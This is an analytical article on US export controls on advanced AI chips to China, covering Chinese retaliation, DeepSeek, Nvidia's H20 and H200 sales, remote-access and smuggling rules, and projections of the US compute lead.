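| May 2023 | Barred operators of key infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker | The October 2022 controls |
| July 2023 | Required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips | The Dutch equipment rule, published days earlier |
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New US chip controls, one day earlier |
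| April 2025 | Required export licences for seven rare earths | President Trump's new tariffs, two days earlier |
| October 2025 | Added five more rare earths and covered some foreign goods containing Chinese ones | A US rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries, ten days earlier |

Beijing gave security reasons for several of these measures, so their link to American policy is inferred partly from timing. The December 2024 ban is the clearest response to chip controls, while the April 2025 rare-earth licences were clearly a response to tariffs. The October 2025 rules were a response to an export control that affected many industries besides chips. CSIS also counts a blocked merger among China's countermeasures. Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower in August 2023 because Chinese regulators hadn't approved it.

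China mostly limited its responses to a few companies and metals until the tariff war of 2025. By mid-April the two countries had raised tariffs on each other above 100 percent, and carmakers outside China soon began running short of rare-earth magnets. In Geneva in May, the two governments cut the tariffs, and China promised to suspend its countermeasures. Washington then restricted sales of chip design software to China, complaining that Beijing was still holding back rare earths. In London in June, negotiators agreed that China would approve rare-earth shipments and the United States would lift the software restriction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that letting Nvidia sell its H20 in China again was part of the same deal.

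Trump responded to the October rules by threatening an extra 100 percent tariff, but when he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, they agreed to suspend China's new rare-earth rules and the American subsidiary rule for a year. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but it kept the rare-earth licensing requirements from April 2025.

These episodes began like the spirals Bateman described, with each government responding to the other's last move. Both ended in a bargain because the damage to each side was too great. Bateman had allowed for this in 2022, when he wrote that China would suffer from escalation too and that some deterrence therefore "almost certainly exists". But he put more weight on the danger that retaliation would speed up decoupling, and in 2025 retaliation mostly made Washington retreat.

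Bateman's prediction that restrictions would be hard to reverse has held up better in Congress than in the White House. Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 in China. In July 2026, senators were preparing to add three bills tightening controls on China to the annual defence bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

The White House then changed direction again. On 16 November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, BIS issued what Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. It restricted Chinese AI developers' use of American chips in overseas data centres and required licences for five more countries from which chips might reach China. Rhodium Group nevertheless expects US policy to end up muddled, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation, while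 Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance.

Bateman was willing to trade technology restrictions for Chinese concessions, but only rarely and for the most important American interests. He gave the example of easing sanctions on Huawei in return for cuts in China's carbon emissions. The October 2025 truce achieved much less. The United States suspended a month-old export control, and in return China suspended rare-earth rules it had announced ten days after that control.

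## What did Bateman expect for China's AI, and what has happened?

Bateman expected AI to change warfare slowly, and he doubted that the United States could keep AI knowledge from China for long. He gave his reasons in the April 2022 report, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The forecast of 2022

To judge how soon AI would matter in war, Bateman considered a fight over Taiwan within the next few years. Most analysts thought the outcome would depend on factors such as China's skill at landing troops, the readiness of Taiwan's defenders and the position of American forces. Bateman wrote that AI "would certainly not be decisive". He cited a study of Chinese military contracts in which the most promising uses of AI were back-office jobs, such as predicting when equipment would need maintenance. He expected the competition to last years or decades, and thought that the longer it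 went on, the less likely American restrictions were to hold China back. He therefore thought that briefly delaying China's armed forces was not worth weakening American research.

In the report's foreword, Eric Schmidt disagreed with Bateman's view that AI warfare was probably a long way off, writing, "I'll take the other side of that bet". Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on the subject. Bateman cited the commission in support of his view, because it had placed the risk of AI changing the outcome of a battle "in the coming decades".

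In a separate economic argument, Bateman suggested judging a technology by how valuable it would be, whether a leading country could defend its position, and whether the chance to compete would soon be gone. He thought AI might be very valuable but that a lead in it would be hard to defend, because researchers publish their methods and competitors can copy or steal algorithms and training data far more easily than they can reproduce a chip factory. China's large stores of data and cheap labour to prepare it might bring a modest lead in fields like facial recognition, but he didn't expect it to be permanent. He concluded that the government should generally not restrict AI software on economic grounds.

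Bateman made an exception for two bottlenecks, advanced chips and top researchers. He wanted to deny China the most advanced chip technology and attract the best researchers, including Chinese ones, to the United States.

His advice to review the sanctions on Chinese supercomputing organisations fits awkwardly with this, because supercomputers and AI data centres use many of the same chips. Bateman accepted that targeting the organisations made some sense, because China now built its own supercomputers instead of importing them. But he worried that opposing all Chinese supercomputing could hinder joint work on climate models, or lead Beijing to withhold some general-purpose technology that China dominated.

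Bateman's last known comments on the chip controls are from his January 2023 NPR interview. He has no known statements on DeepSeek, Huawei's AI chips or Nvidia's later sales to China, although he may have discussed them on his podcast. In his first episode as host, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares 2025), he interviewed Nate Soares, who argued that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity and that the United States and China should join other countries to stop it. Two of Bateman's colleagues, Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), gave Carnegie's response to DeepSeek in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*.

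### Two readings of DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had spent $5.6 million training a model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A month later it released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek charged very low prices for R1, and American technology shares plunged.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers short of chips were learning to use them more efficiently. The next day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) called that view shortsighted. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also argued for better controls rather than fewer. The version in The Wire China blamed gaps in the rules, including smuggling and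 the sale of chips that matched the restricted ones.

DeepSeek arrived at the $5.6 million figure by pricing about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour, and left out the cost of earlier experiments. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay within the 2022 export limits, so DeepSeek's model is weak evidence of what a Chinese company can do without good American chips.

In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen, who had defended the controls in 2022, found some merit in the argument that they had failed to restrain China's AI, but rejected the idea that leading AI no longer needs huge numbers of advanced chips. He also traced some of DeepSeek's methods to High-Flyer, the investment firm it grew out of, which had long worked on getting more out of its computers. That makes it harder to attribute DeepSeek's efficiency to the controls.

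A company with more chips still has an advantage when training methods become more efficient. If a new technique halves the compute needed to train a model, a company with six times as many chips as its rival can use the technique too and still run six times as many experiments. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them. Bateman had expected AI knowledge to spread in this way.

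### The H20 and the H200

After BIS tightened its limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Its processing score was 2,368, about half the 4,800 limit. In *EMERGENCY POD*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI chips, told Schneider that the rules didn't limit how fast a chip could read its own memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 the best memory available. A chatbot produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and each time the chip has to fetch much of the model from memory. Fast memory therefore makes even a modest processor useful for running AI models, particularly those that write out long reasoning.

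The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and by August had required that the government get 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump went much further and allowed sales of the H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the original threshold. Another of Bateman's colleagues, Phillips-Robins (2025), thought in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Trump could still preserve the American lead. Formal approval came on 13 January 2026 with a 25 percent fee, according to Moretti (2026) in *U.S. chip policy on China*, a commentary for a Chinese state weekly.

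According to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, Washington approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but by mid-May 2026 Nvidia hadn't sold them any, this time because the Chinese government objected.

Supporters had argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. CNAS, a Washington think tank, countered in *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) that the sales were unlikely to create lasting dependence. Beijing's refusal supports this, since a government willing to turn down better chips isn't likely to stay dependent on them for convenience. But it also means that Washington can't undo the effects of its restrictions just by offering to sell again. After two reversals in a year, a Chinese company buying American chips would have to plan for another ban.

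### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies could also use advanced American chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. Export controls largely did not cover this until 19 November 2026, when BIS's remote-access rule took effect. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule for BIS.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to sell chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the limit as a combined processing score of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between them.

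According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials will decide licence applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so it is too early to know how much rented compute China will lose.

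BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore company now under US investigation, illustrates the problem officials had in mind. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how it grew, drawing partly on *New York Times* reporting. In October 2023, BIS extended its chip controls to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. Three weeks later, Megaspeed passed to a newly formed Singaporean owner, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but after Alibaba committed to becoming a major customer, lenders and investors provided billions of dollars for chips. Suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

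Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said he "regretfully" believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had broken the rules. He also said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Huang didn't say how many chips had been diverted, which McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, considers the most important question of the hearings.

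### Huawei's shortfall

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia for AI chips. David Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that converts each company's chips into equivalent numbers of Nvidia B300s to account for differences in performance. It puts Huawei's 2026 production at between 62,000 and 160,000 B300s, roughly 1 to 2 percent of the American side's total of about 6.89 million. Feith adds that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called the shortage of advanced chips a major constraint.

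But Chinese developers have far more compute than Huawei could provide. Rhodium Group projects that, without tighter enforcement, the United States will have about six times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms can access. If those firms had only Huawei's chips, a ratio of 50 or more would be more plausible. The estimates aren't directly comparable, because one counts a year's production and the other chips already installed. Still, the difference suggests that China depends heavily on foreign chips that its companies bought earlier, rent abroad or get from smugglers.

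### The lag and the missing comparison

Despite the shortage, the best Chinese models are close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, about three months behind the best models that companies offer only as a service. Kimi was the leading open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

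Such a short lag fits Bateman's view that a lead in AI is hard to defend. But it doesn't show whether the chip controls worked, because it compares China with the United States. Measuring their effect would require comparing China's position now with where it would be if it had been free to buy all the chips it wanted. If it would have drawn level with the United States by now, the controls have set it back three months. If it would have been three months ahead, they have set it back six. If weaker funding or research would have left it three months behind anyway, they have had no effect.

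Raschka's figures for American models show that much besides export controls affects the lag. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, although no export control limits the chips Amazon can buy.

Smuggling and renting make the effect of the controls even harder to judge. We can learn little about what the controls would do if enforced from a Chinese model trained on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, because it shows what happens when they leak. Better algorithms are harder to interpret. Some may be a response to scarcity, which would make them a drawback of the controls, while others would have appeared anyway. American lawmakers also accuse Chinese developers of training on the answers of American models, which would let them catch up without repeating all the expensive research.

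A benchmark also measures how well a model answers, not how many copies of it a company can run. China could come close to the best American scores and still lack the chips to serve as many users or run as many AI agents for research.

### Is it worth holding back the chips?

The case for the controls rests on chips more than on benchmark scores. Chinese companies can copy a published algorithm in weeks, but Huawei can't quickly copy the factories and machines used to make Nvidia's products. McGuire made this argument at length to Schneider in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. By this account, Chinese models have stayed close to American ones because of leaks that Washington can still stop, and China would fall further behind if it did.

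The possibility that AI will soon build better AI makes the argument much stronger. Developers already use models to write code and help with research, and Rhodium Group thinks models that build their successors without human help may be near. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls argue that the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in compute before such models arrive. If the first country to build them gains a decisive lead, being even a few months ahead would matter a great deal. AI would then meet Bateman's conditions for a restriction, because the lead would be defensible and the chance to compete would be closing. If the effects come gradually, his 2022 judgement still stands.

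Bateman's doubts about military AI look weaker. The day before Huang's Senate hearing, the National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. Bateman knew that supercomputers were important for codebreaking, but he judged the near-term importance of AI by whether it could decide a battle over Taiwan. He may still be right about such a battle, but AI has become a serious security problem sooner than his example suggested, and events have moved towards Schmidt's side of the bet. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) calls the relaxation of chip controls the most worrisome part of Trump's technology policy towards China.

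Critics still argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers captive customers. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the restrictions gained time, but argues that they also created a separate Chinese industry beyond Western influence. Huang argues that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China using American compute.

Rhodium Group projected American compute as a multiple of what Chinese firms would have under two policies. Under the looser policy, American cloud companies would rent compute to Chinese customers. The tighter one would end H200 licences and crack down on smuggling and remote access.

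| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given rate of Chinese growth, tighter controls leave the United States further ahead. But critics believe that the controls raise that rate. If tightening them turned slow growth into quick growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the looser policy with slow growth. American companies would have given up their Chinese revenue, and the United States would have gained only a larger lead in the meantime. Beijing's refusal of the H200 makes that outcome less likely, because it suggests that China will keep building up its own chipmakers even when Washington offers to sell.
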